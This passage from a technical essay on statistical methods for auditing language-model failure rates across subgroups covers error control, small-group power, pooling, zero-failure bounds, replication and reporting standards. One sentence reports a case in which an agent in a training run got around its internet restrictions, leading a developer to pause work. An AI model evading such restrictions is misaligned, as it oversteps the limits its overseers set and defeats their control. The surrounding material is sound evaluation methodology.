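If a flag only leads to more testing, a false one wastes some prompts. Suppose an audit with a false discovery rate of 20% flags 20 subgroups, and the evaluator tests each again on 131 new prompts. About four of the flags would be false, and retesting those would take about 520 prompts. A stricter rule would save these prompts but would also miss some real failure modes, which evaluators might never look at again. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes the false discovery rate as a common choice for exploration, and the family-wise error rate as the better choice when false discoveries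 are intolerable or most null hypotheses are probably true.

A false flag does more harm when it leads to a mitigation. The developer might add a filter that makes the model refuse more questions from the flagged group, and if the flag is false, those users get a less useful model for no benefit. Each false flag adds similar harm, so the relevant measure is the expected number of false flags, called the *per-family error rate*. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) recommends this measure for minimizing the number of false positives, and the family-wise error rate when false positives after the first matter little. Testing 200 subgroups at a level of 0.5% each keeps the expected number of false flags at or below one.

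A public claim, such as "this model is less safe for Swahili speakers", calls for controlling the family-wise error rate because readers often see only the most striking flags. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) warns that the false discovery rate among a selected subset of flags can exceed its target.

The family-wise error rate also suits flags that block a release, because a single false flag is enough to delay it. But the right error level depends on how severe the harm is. Under the rule derived in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a model should be released only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L, where L is how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. When L is 100, a probability of about 1% that the model is unsafe is enough to justify waiting. An evaluator can therefore hold up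 a release to investigate a flag for a severe harm, even when the evidence is too weak to publish.

Claiming that no subgroup is failing requires stricter error control than flagging subgroups for exploration. Cherian and Candès argue that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate of good performance. Auditors usually recheck flagged subgroups but tend to stop investigating certified ones. Certificates also outnumber flags. If an audit flags 10 of 200 subgroups and certifies the other 190, and 10% of the flags and 10% of the certificates are wrong, then one flag is false and 19 certified subgroups are failing.

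### Small and vulnerable groups

The main objection to these corrections is that they miss failures in small subgroups. Suppose the reference rate is 2% and the model fails on 6% of prompts in two subgroups, one with 300 prompts and one with 30. An uncorrected test at the 5% level flags the larger subgroup 97% of the time and the smaller one 27% of the time. With Bonferroni's rule for 200 subgroups, these chances fall to 63% and 0.8%. Speakers of rare languages and people with several vulnerabilities are often in such small subgroups.

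For some outcomes, a small group can't produce a significant result. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model gives 90% of people an unfavorable decision, a group needs at least 35 members to show significant discrimination, even if every member gets one. Rare failures are easier to detect. With a reference rate of 2%, three failures in three prompts would be significant even after a correction for 200 tests. In safety audits, the correction therefore mainly hides moderate increases.

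The surest remedy is to collect more prompts. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance for subgroups of unequal size. With 400 prompts instead of 30, the smaller subgroup would have an 83% chance of being flagged even under Bonferroni's rule. But this assumes that the evaluator can find typical prompts from the group. If the group accounts for 0.3% of traffic, a random sample would need about 133,000 prompts to include 400 from it. The evaluator can avoid this by sampling the group more heavily and giving its prompts correspondingly less weight in the overall failure rate.

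The evaluator can also give vulnerable groups a larger share of the permitted error before seeing the results. Bonferroni's rule allows unequal shares, provided they add up to the total. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses such shares to certify settings for safe text generation. If ten priority groups split half of a 5% total equally, each is tested at a level of 0.25%, ten times what it would get if all groups had equal shares. The test loses some power for the other 190 groups. For one with 300 prompts and a 6% failure rate, the chance of a flag falls from 63% to 53%. This approach assumes that the evaluator can identify in advance which groups need protection.

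Testing a short priority list separately gives those groups even more power. *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023) describes controlling errors in layers when researchers make decisions at several levels. If the priority list has its own 5% budget, auditors can test each of its ten groups at the 0.5% level, but the chance of any false flag in the whole audit can then reach 10%. Splitting one 5% budget equally between the two lists would be the same as the weighting above. Separate budgets make most sense when the lists lead to separate decisions, for example if results on the short list determine whether to release the model and results on the long list guide further testing.

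The table shows what these choices mean for a priority group with 30 prompts.

| Method | Level | Failures needed for a flag | Chance of a flag if 6% fail | Chance of a flag if 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 3 | 27% | 96% |
| Equal shares for 200 groups | 0.025% | 6 | 0.8% | 57% |
| Half the budget for ten priority groups | 0.25% | 5 | 3% | 74% |
| Separate 5% budget for ten priority groups | 0.5% | 4 | 10% | 88% |

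Weights and priority lists help with severe problems, but neither makes 30 prompts enough to detect a 6% failure rate reliably.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Another reply is to pool information across related groups. According to *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), Gelman, Hill and Yajima advocate this approach, which changes the estimates themselves, while the usual corrections change only significance thresholds or interval widths. An *empirical Bayes* estimate combines a group's observed rate with a prediction based on other groups:

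estimate = (A × observed rate + σ² × predicted rate) / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and A measures how much the groups' true rates vary around their predictions. Small groups have a large σ², so their estimates move furthest toward the prediction.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four language models and a range of question sets divided by topic or task. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with each group's own accuracy. The confidence intervals were 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%.

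These are averages over many groups, and an unusual group can fare much worse. Suppose a group has 6 failures in 30 prompts, or 20%, and the rate predicted from other groups is 4%. If true rates typically differ from their predictions by two percentage points, the pooled estimate is only 5.1%. If they typically differ by five points, it is 9.1%. If the group's true rate is 20%, pooling would hide most of the problem.

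Pooling assumes that the groups resemble one another, which is what a subgroup audit is meant to check. The simplest version, used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), assumes that the groups' true values follow a bell curve around a common mean. More cautious versions allow for some chance that a group is unlike the rest. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) compared both kinds of model on a medical trial with ten disease subtypes. The simplest version added as much information to each subtype's estimate as 54 to 78 patients would. The cautious versions added less, but still much more than the subtype's own patients did. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a low estimate alone should not be enough to rule out a problem in a small group.

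An audit should list a group as unresolved if it remains too small to judge. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a disparity score that is zero whenever the confidence interval includes zero. This can stop a developer from training a model to fix a disparity that is only random noise. But in an audit report, a group with a large but uncertain disparity would get the same score as one with thousands of safe responses.

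### When one transcript is enough

For the most severe harms, a developer may need to act before anyone has measured a subgroup's failure rate. If a model fails on one in 100,000 prompts on some topic, an audit of 10,000 such prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures. But a service that receives a million of these prompts a day would produce about ten failures daily.

Kaur distinguishes evidence about a failure rate from evidence about what a model can do. If a test for a dangerous capability wrongly reports success 1% of the time, then by Kaur's formula a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A clean benchmark result barely changes these odds, because a model that rarely shows the capability would probably pass anyway.

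The same transcript may be weak evidence about the failure rate. One failure in 520 prompts raises the odds of a 0.1% rate over a 0.05% rate by a factor of only about 1.5. It also favors a rate of 0.5% over 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would usually fail more than once. The case for acting on a single transcript therefore depends on the severity of the harm and the proof that the model can cause it.

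Drug regulators use similar reasoning. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a single case of a serious and unexpected reaction in a drug trial can be enough to require a report if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drug exposure, as some liver injuries are. AI developers have also acted on individual incidents. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

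Before acting on a transcript, the evaluator should have an expert confirm that the response is dangerous and check that the prompt, response and settings are authentic. Rerunning the prompt shows how easily the failure recurs, but the original failure still counts even if a few reruns give safe responses.

### What zero failures shows

A subgroup without a flag may be safe, or the audit may have too little data to show that it isn't. Even zero failures leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

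p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 100 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the approximation 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the bounds must hold for 200 groups at once, Bonferroni's rule replaces 0.05 with 0.05/200, which raises the bound for 100 prompts to 8.0%.

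| Prompts in the group, none failing | Upper bound for one group | Upper bound for each of 200 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 24.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The wider bounds are necessary when the evaluator wants to certify some groups and not others, but an all-or-nothing claim needs no correction. Suppose the evaluator commits to saying "every group's rate is below 3%" only if all 200 groups have zero failures in 100 prompts each. The evaluator can make this claim wrongly only if a group with a rate of at least 3% shows no failures, which happens less than 5% of the time. But even a very safe model will rarely pass. A model that fails on just one prompt in 1,000 has almost no chance of completing all 20,000 prompts without a failure.

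An upper bound is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using 95% bounds in later predictions or decisions to be conservative can backfire. If all 200 groups had zero failures, using 8% as the estimate for each would predict 1,600 failures in the next 20,000 prompts, although the last 20,000 produced none. An evaluator with relevant earlier evidence can combine it with the new data. If that evidence suggests a rate of 1% and deserves as much weight as 100 prompts, 100 new prompts without a failure lower the estimate to 0.5%.

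Whether a clean result is good enough depends on the highest error rate the evaluator will tolerate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation method on 20 components with no real signal and found no false alarms. The upper bound on the false alarm rate was still 13.9%, so the method passed only because the tolerance was 20%. For language models, Kaur notes that zero failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time would also show no failures in 59% of such tests, so a clean result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

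These calculations require independent prompts, and Kaur shows that similar prompts make a clean result more likely at any given failure rate. Readers also need to know what the evaluator counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google counted a challenge as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go directly into a formula for independent trials. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, because four failures in 1,000 prompts would also round to 0%.

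### Certificates for every subgroup

When a model has some failures, the evaluator can still calculate upper bounds on the failure rate that hold for every subgroup at once. Cherian and Candès do this with the bootstrap. Let s = σ × max(share, 0.01)^(3/2), where "share" is a group's share of the data and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all records. For failure rates and a fixed reference, their method works as follows:

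1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. Measure how far each group's failure rate in the new sample falls below its original rate. Multiply this by the group's share of the original data and its share of the new sample, then divide by s.
3. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value t that only 5% of the recorded results exceed.
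5. Add t × s/share² to each group's original failure rate to get its upper bound.

Using the largest result accounts for overlap between groups, so the bounds can be tighter than Bonferroni's. Scaling by s keeps noise in tiny groups from setting the margin for every group. For groups with at least 1% of the data, the margin is proportional to 1/√share, so quartering a group's share doubles its margin. Below 1%, quartering the share makes the margin 16 times as wide. With 200 equal groups, each has a 0.5% share and a margin 2.8 times as wide as the square-root rule would give.

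Cherian and Candès also offer a yes-or-no certificate, which states only that a group's rate is below a chosen limit. The evaluator issues it if the observed rate is below the limit by at least a bootstrap value divided by the group's share. The certificate is less informative but can be more powerful in some settings, and the method controls the probability of issuing any false certificate.

Both methods were tested on artificial data, where the true errors of a simple prediction model were known. The groups were overlapping ranges of the input, and a group should have been certified if its mean squared error was below 0.5. Each row of the table comes from 200 simulated audits, with a target of a 90% chance that all bounds hold at once.

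| Records in the audit | Audits in which all bounds held | Deserving groups certified by bounds | Deserving groups certified by the yes-or-no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% | 15% |
| 200 | 81% | 27% | 27% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% | 41% |
| 800 | 88.5% | 61% | 56% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% | 71% |

With 200 records, 19% of audits contained at least one false bound, nearly twice the intended 10%. That figure comes from 200 simulations, so chance would typically move it by only about two percentage points. The yes-or-no certificates had a similar problem in a harder test, where every group's true error was about equal to the limit. Between 14.5% and 17% of audits contained a false certificate with up to 400 records, falling to 9.5% with 1,600. Power was low in small audits even though the bounds were too narrow. Without the scaling by s, power was only 38% with 1,600 records.

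If the audit contains no failures, the bootstrap margins are all zero. For rare failures and small groups, exact binomial bounds with Bonferroni's rule are safer, though wider. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, used exact bounds to check how often a system that classifies medical images would choose a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a serious skin cancer. They certified an error rate below 5% for serious skin cancers as a whole but refused to certify it for squamous cell carcinoma, although the system had made no errors in 42 cases. The upper bound was 21.6% after a correction for about 1,350 tests and would have been 6.9% without one, so the group was too small either way. Certification would have required 59 error-free cases without the correction and about 200 with it.

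Language applications face the same limits. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to guarantee an error rate below 10% for each of eight kinds of user request. Only the largest group, with 167 examples, had enough data. The other seven had between 32 and 78 examples each. For such systems, the paper recommends guaranteeing the overall error rate and monitoring each group's error rate without a formal guarantee.

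## Replicating a subgroup failure before reporting it

A subgroup failure can reappear in held-out data and still be a false alarm, because both halves of an audit share the same flaws, such as one author's unusual way of writing prompts. Bogomolov and Heller (2023), in *Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, argue that in medical and genetic research, too, splitting a sample at random can't show that a finding replicates, because every part contains the same biases. The evaluator has to repeat the test with something changed, and the choice of what to change determines which explanations the repetition can rule out.

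### Four ways to repeat a test

| Repetition | Explanation it can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, new responses | The model happened to give unusually bad responses | The prompts were an unlucky selection |
| New prompts from the same source | The prompts were an unlucky selection | The source has a peculiar style |
| Prompts from another team or generator | The first source's style caused the failures | The judge mislabels responses in this subgroup |
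| A different judge | The first judge's errors created the difference | Both judges make the same errors |

Changing the judge is often the easiest way to replicate a subgroup failure, because the new judge can label stored responses. But another language model may misread the same idioms as the first, so a person who knows the language or subject makes a better second judge.

Distinguishing replications from extensions helps in interpreting the results. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher of science Edouard Machery. A *replication* draws a new sample from the same population and keeps everything else the same, so it tests whether the original result was reliable. An *extension* changes the population or a fixed part of the design, such as how researchers measure the outcome, and tests how widely the result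 holds. Testing on new prompts from the same source is a replication, while using another team's prompts or a new judge is an extension.

If a large replication fails, the original finding was probably due to chance. If an extension fails, the finding may be true but narrower than the evaluator thought. For example, a model might fail on 6% of medication questions from a patient forum but only 2% of those written by doctors. The evaluator should report a problem with forum-style questions, not with medication questions in general. Alongi and colleagues treat replication and extension as ends of a continuum, since researchers can rarely be sure that two samples come from the same population.

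A successful extension is more convincing than a successful replication, because different sources are unlikely to share the same bias. Bogomolov and Heller's example is leukemia, which was unusually common both among radiologists and among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. These groups had little in common except radiation. Similarly, if a failure appears both in real user traffic and in prompts written by clinicians, a bias in either source is unlikely to explain it. The 100-prompt checks by Madras and colleagues used new prompts written by the same model as the original ones, so they count as replications.

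An evaluator should replicate a subgroup failure on the model version where it first appeared, before the developer retires that version. If the failure is absent from a newer version, the developer may have fixed it, or it may never have existed. Telling these apart requires testing the old version as well.

### Requiring evidence in each study

Pooling the original data with the follow-up data can produce a very small p-value even when the follow-up data show no raised failure rate. Suppose that the reference rate is 2%, the first team's 300 prompts produce 30 failures, and a second team's 300 prompts produce six, which is exactly 2%. The pooled data have 36 failures in 600, or 6%, and the p-value against the reference rate is below 0.0000001. The pooled test shows only that the rate is raised in at least one of the two sets, which the first set had already shown.

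*Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings* (Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini, 2013) therefore uses a stricter null hypothesis, that the effect exists in at most one study. Rejecting it means concluding that the effect exists in at least two. With two studies and one subgroup, the test compares the larger of the two p-values with 0.05.

For example, suppose an evaluator names a subgroup in advance and finds 15 failures in 300 prompts, with a p-value of 0.0012. A follow-up with another team's prompts finds 9 failures in 180, with a p-value of 0.011. The larger p-value, 0.011, is below 0.05, so the failure has replicated at the 5% level. In the pooled example, the larger p-value is 0.56, so the failure has not replicated.

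Requiring a p-value of 0.05 or lower in both studies limits the chance of a false claim of replication to 5%. The claim is false if the subgroup is sound in at least one study, and that study's p-value will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. If the subgroup is sound in both studies and the studies are independent, the chance is at most 0.25%.

This standard doesn't account for the size of the effect. Given enough data, a subgroup failure would count as replicated if its rate was 10% in one study and 2.5% in another. An evaluator who wants to exclude small effects can build a margin into the null hypothesis, for instance by testing whether both rates exceed 4%.

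With more than two studies, the evaluator can use a *partial conjunction* test to check whether the failure exists in at least r of n studies. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes Benjamini and Heller's method: it ignores the r − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest with any valid test of whether at least one effect is real. Suppose three teams write prompts for the same subgroup and get p-values of 0.0004, 0.012 and 0.20. To test for a failure in at least two of the prompt sets, the evaluator drops the 0.0004 and applies Bonferroni's rule to the other two, which gives 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. To test for a failure in all three, the evaluator drops the two smallest p-values, which leaves 0.20.

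The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure exists in at least two of the three sets. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same method on datasets that differ in language, subject or genre, to count how many an effect holds in. The count doesn't show which datasets these are, and if a team wrote too few prompts, the count can be low even when the failure exists in every set.

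### Following up only the worst subgroups

An audit usually tests many subgroups and follows up a few. Correcting only the follow-up p-values for multiple testing would show which subgroups fail in the follow-up, but not which fail in both studies. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to each study separately and reporting the subgroups flagged in both can be much worse.

Suppose the first team's prompts cause failures in 100 subgroups, the second team's cause failures in 100 different ones, and both effects are too strong to miss. In the original study, BH at 5% flags the first 100 subgroups and two or three others by chance. Those two or three do fail on the second team's prompts, so the follow-up flags them again. No subgroup truly fails in both studies, so every claim of replication is false. Bogomolov and Heller (2012) show in *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary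 study of high dimension* that the false discovery rate of this approach can reach 100%.

They solve the problem by requiring each subgroup to pass two thresholds at once. If the evaluator tests m subgroups, follows up R of them, and tolerates a false discovery rate of q, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide q into two parts, q₁ for the original audit and q₂ for the follow-up.
2. For each number k, count the subgroups with an audit p-value of at most kq₁/m and a follow-up p-value of at most kq₂/R.
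3. Find the largest k for which this count equals k, and report those k subgroups as replicated.

The audit p-value is thus adjusted for all m subgroups, but the follow-up p-value is adjusted only for the R that the evaluator followed up. Suppose an audit of 200 subgroups flags five, and the evaluator sets q₁ and q₂ to 0.05 each.

| Subgroup | Audit p-value | Follow-up p-value | r-value |
|---|---|---|---|
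| Stopping a medicine | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Swahili medical prompts | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Eating disorders | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Khmer legal prompts | 0.0006 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Tax advice | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

When k is 3, the thresholds are 0.00075 and 0.03, and three subgroups meet both: stopping a medicine, Swahili medical prompts and Khmer legal prompts. The count is still three when k is 4 or 5, so these three are the replicated failures. The last column gives the *r-value*, a measure from Heller and colleagues. It is the lowest false discovery rate at which a finding counts as replicated, so all three have r-values below 0.10. If the evaluator had instead applied BH to the larger p-value from each of the 200 subgroups, only stopping a medicine would have passed.

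The guarantee assumes that the audit's p-values are independent, but those of overlapping subgroups are not. To allow for any dependence, the evaluator can divide q₁ by the Benjamini-Yekutieli divisor, which is 5.88 for 200 subgroups. Only the first subgroup, stopping a medicine, then passes. Another version of the procedure controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence within each study. With 5% allotted to each stage, a subgroup must have an audit p-value of at most 0.05/200 and a follow-up p-value of at most 0.05/5. Again, only stopping a medicine passes.

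Heller and colleagues gain power by assuming that at least a certain share of the candidates have no effect in either study. They suggest 80% for whole-genome scans. In one scan of 635,547 genetic variants for links to Crohn's disease, researchers followed up 126 variants and highlighted 30 as convincingly replicated, based on the follow-up p-values. The r-values supported 52, including all 30. In a study of kidney disease, seven variants replicated under the 80% assumption but only five without it. An evaluator who chose 200 subgroups because they seemed risky has less reason to assume that most are sound, so the table doesn't include any such assumption.

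### How many prompts a follow-up needs

A follow-up should have high power, because people will treat a negative result as a verdict on the original finding. The sample-size formula for a single subgroup also works here, with a power of 90% instead of 80%, which raises z₂ from 0.842 to 1.282. For a true failure rate of 6%, a reference rate of 2% and a test at the 5% level,

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 1.282 × 0.237) / 0.04]² ≈ 180

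An exact binomial test with 180 prompts requires eight failures and has 85% power. It first reaches 90% at 194 prompts.

The winner's curse inflates the audit's observed rate, making it a poor guide to the true rate. Alongi and colleagues cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects averaging about half the original size. If the same happened to a subgroup with an observed rate of 6%, the excess would fall from four percentage points to two, and the true rate would be 4%. The follow-up would then need about 580 prompts. With 180, the exact test would confirm the excess only 43% of the time.

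| True failure rate | Prompts for a single follow-up | Prompts for each of five follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 180 | 250 |
| 4% | 580 | 830 |

In the last column, each subgroup is tested at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false confirmation at or below 5%. Five follow-ups at the cautious size need more than 4,000 prompts, so an evaluator with a small budget should test fewer candidates, with enough prompts for each. If a source can't supply hundreds of new prompts, as with a rare language, the report should say that the finding awaits replication.

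### When a replication fails

Suppose the evaluator follows up with only 50 prompts. The exact test requires at least four failures for significance, and if the true rate is 6%, it will miss the problem 65% of the time. If two of the 50 prompts fail, the result isn't statistically significant, but it gives a developer no reason to dismiss the original finding as a fluke, because two failures are slightly more likely if the true rate is 6% (23%) than if it is 2% (19%). The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so the follow-up provides little evidence for or against the original claim.

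With 12 failures in 580 prompts, the interval would be 1.2% to 3.6%. That excludes the 4% rate the follow-up was designed to detect, so the evaluator could reasonably withdraw the original claim, or limit it to prompts from the original source if the follow-up prompts came from another team.

Alongi and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a noisy study can make a finding seem not to replicate. Two research topics each have two studies of 25 observations. In the first topic, a precise study gives near certainty that the effect exceeds a chosen threshold, while a noisy study leaves the probability at 50%. In the second, two noisy studies give 88% and 83%. Comparing the studies suggests that the finding replicates only in the second topic, but the noisy study in the first has too little information to contradict the precise one. When a single model combines the studies in each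 topic, the probability that the underlying effect exceeds the threshold is about 80% in both.

Whether a result counts as replicated also depends on the definition of success. A recent project retested 274 claims from the social and behavioral sciences, and 55% of the replications were statistically significant in the original direction. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 other measures. An evaluator should therefore choose both the measure of success and the number of prompts before running the follow-up.

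### The record of subgroup claims in medicine

Medical researchers have made subgroup claims for decades, for instance that a drug works better in women or in older patients. They usually support these claims with an *interaction test*, which tests whether the treatment's effect differs between the groups. A significant benefit for women and a non-significant one for men doesn't show that the effect differs, because the trial may have included fewer men.

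The abstracts of 64 randomized trials that reported subgroup differences contained 117 such claims. A significant interaction test supported only 46 (39%) of them. Of those 46, the researchers had planned 13 in advance and had corrected one for multiple testing. By July 2016, later trials or meta-analyses had tried to corroborate only five, and none found a significant subgroup difference.

Five attempts are too few to show that nearly all such claims are false. Even if the five were a random sample and every attempt had perfect power, up to 45% of the claims could be true. Real attempts have less power, so the share could be higher. It is clearer that hardly anyone checked. A later review, *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, covered 379 cancer trials with more than 330,000 participants and rated most of their subgroup claims low or very low in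 credibility.

Those ratings used ICEMAN, a questionnaire for judging a subgroup claim when nobody has replicated it. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, reduced 36 criteria from earlier publications to five questions for a single trial:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
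2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the subgroup depends on a continuous variable such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs?

The rater then places the claim in one of four bands, from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance of being true) to high (more than 75%). The p-value counts no more than the other answers, so a claim with a borderline p-value can be fairly credible, and a tiny p-value alone may not be enough to make a claim fairly credible.

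The questions about chance, the number of subgroups and arbitrary cutoffs apply directly to model evaluation. The equivalent of an interaction test compares the failure rate inside a subgroup with the rate outside it or, for a claim about an update, tests whether the update changed the failure rate more inside the subgroup than outside. The number of subgroups matters even more than in medicine because an automated search can try a million combinations. Arbitrary cutoffs include the number of clusters and the prompt length that counts as "long".

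Predicting the direction of a subgroup difference is less informative in a safety audit, because evaluators nearly always look for higher failure rates. An open-ended search also starts with no prediction. But an evaluator can write down what the search found and collect new prompts to test it within days, whereas a new drug trial may take years. Such a follow-up is stronger evidence than a prediction made before the first study.

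A subgroup failure is more credible if earlier, related models failed in the same way. If they didn't, that is only weak evidence against it, because new models can fail on different subgroups.

ICEMAN doesn't ask whether a judge labeled the responses correctly, which can matter more in a chatbot evaluation than in a trial that counts deaths. Its percentages also shouldn't carry over to AI evaluations. Schandelmaier and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and doubt there will ever be enough replications to check the ratings. They also acknowledge that the questions may not cover everything relevant to subgroups found by algorithms. Evaluators can collect new data far more cheaply than medical researchers, so they should use such a questionnaire to decide what to replicate first, not as a substitute for replication.

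### What to report

A reader needs eight pieces of information to judge a claim that a model fails more often in some subgroup:

- The subgroup's rule, in words that another team could apply to new prompts. A cluster number from one embedding model gives nobody else a way to repeat the test.
- Every subgroup tested or, for an open-ended search, the full procedure and the hypotheses it abandoned. The same p-value can be strong evidence after one test and worthless after a thousand.
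- The null hypothesis, including the reference rate and any margin. A failure rate of 3% is above an average of 2% but below a limit of 4%.
- The error rate and the method that controls it, because a flag means more under a 5% family-wise error rate than under a 10% false discovery rate.
- The results on held-out data and in each replication, including failed ones, with a note of what changed. If evaluators publish only the successes, replication becomes another search.
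- The failure rate with its counts and confidence interval, from data that played no part in the search. Nine failures in 180 prompts, for example, is a rate of 5% with an interval of 2.7% to 9.2%, so the true rate could be barely above the reference or more than four times as high.
- The judge's identity and instructions, and its error rates within the subgroup. A single agreement score is not enough. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false findings is highest when agreement with humans is "almost perfect".
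- The model's exact version, its settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the test dates. Without these, a failed replication might only mean that the second team tested a different system.

Current official guidance covers some of this list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to report the model's version and settings, the judge's version and prompt, and to what extent humans checked the judge's labels. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks for potential conflicts of interest, a useful addition when a developer tests its own model. But it does not ask how many comparisons the evaluators made, so they could follow it fully and still present the worst of 200 subgroups as if it were the only one they tested.

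*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using power analysis to assess the number of test items. It also recommends documenting each change to the test procedure and its effect on the results, and checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. For a subgroup claim, that sample must represent the subgroup as well as the whole test. However, the document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most subgroup safety audits fall outside its scope.

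In the United States, NIST sought comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. Researchers have proposed other formats. *Audit Cards* (2025) would have auditors describe who they are, what access they had, and how they protected the integrity of the process. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is better suited to a subgroup search because it requires evaluators to register their plans in advance, so readers could compare the planned subgroups with the reported ones. For an open-ended search, the evaluator could register the search procedure and then register each follow-up separately.

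Practice lags well behind all these proposals. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 AI benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Full disclosure can also be dangerous, because attackers can use a precise rule for which prompts make a model give weapons advice. The Canadian guidance suggests giving developers the detailed findings, sharing sensitive information with trusted bodies such as governments under suitable controls, and publishing only what would not help an attacker. The number of subgroups searched, the error rate and the confidence interval don't reveal how to cause the failure, so evaluators can publish them even when they have to keep the rule private.

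The same guidance recommends keeping a large share of test prompts unpublished, because developers may train later models on anything public. An evaluator who writes 1,200 prompts for a follow-up could use half to replicate the failure and keep the other half private to test any fix the developer later announces.
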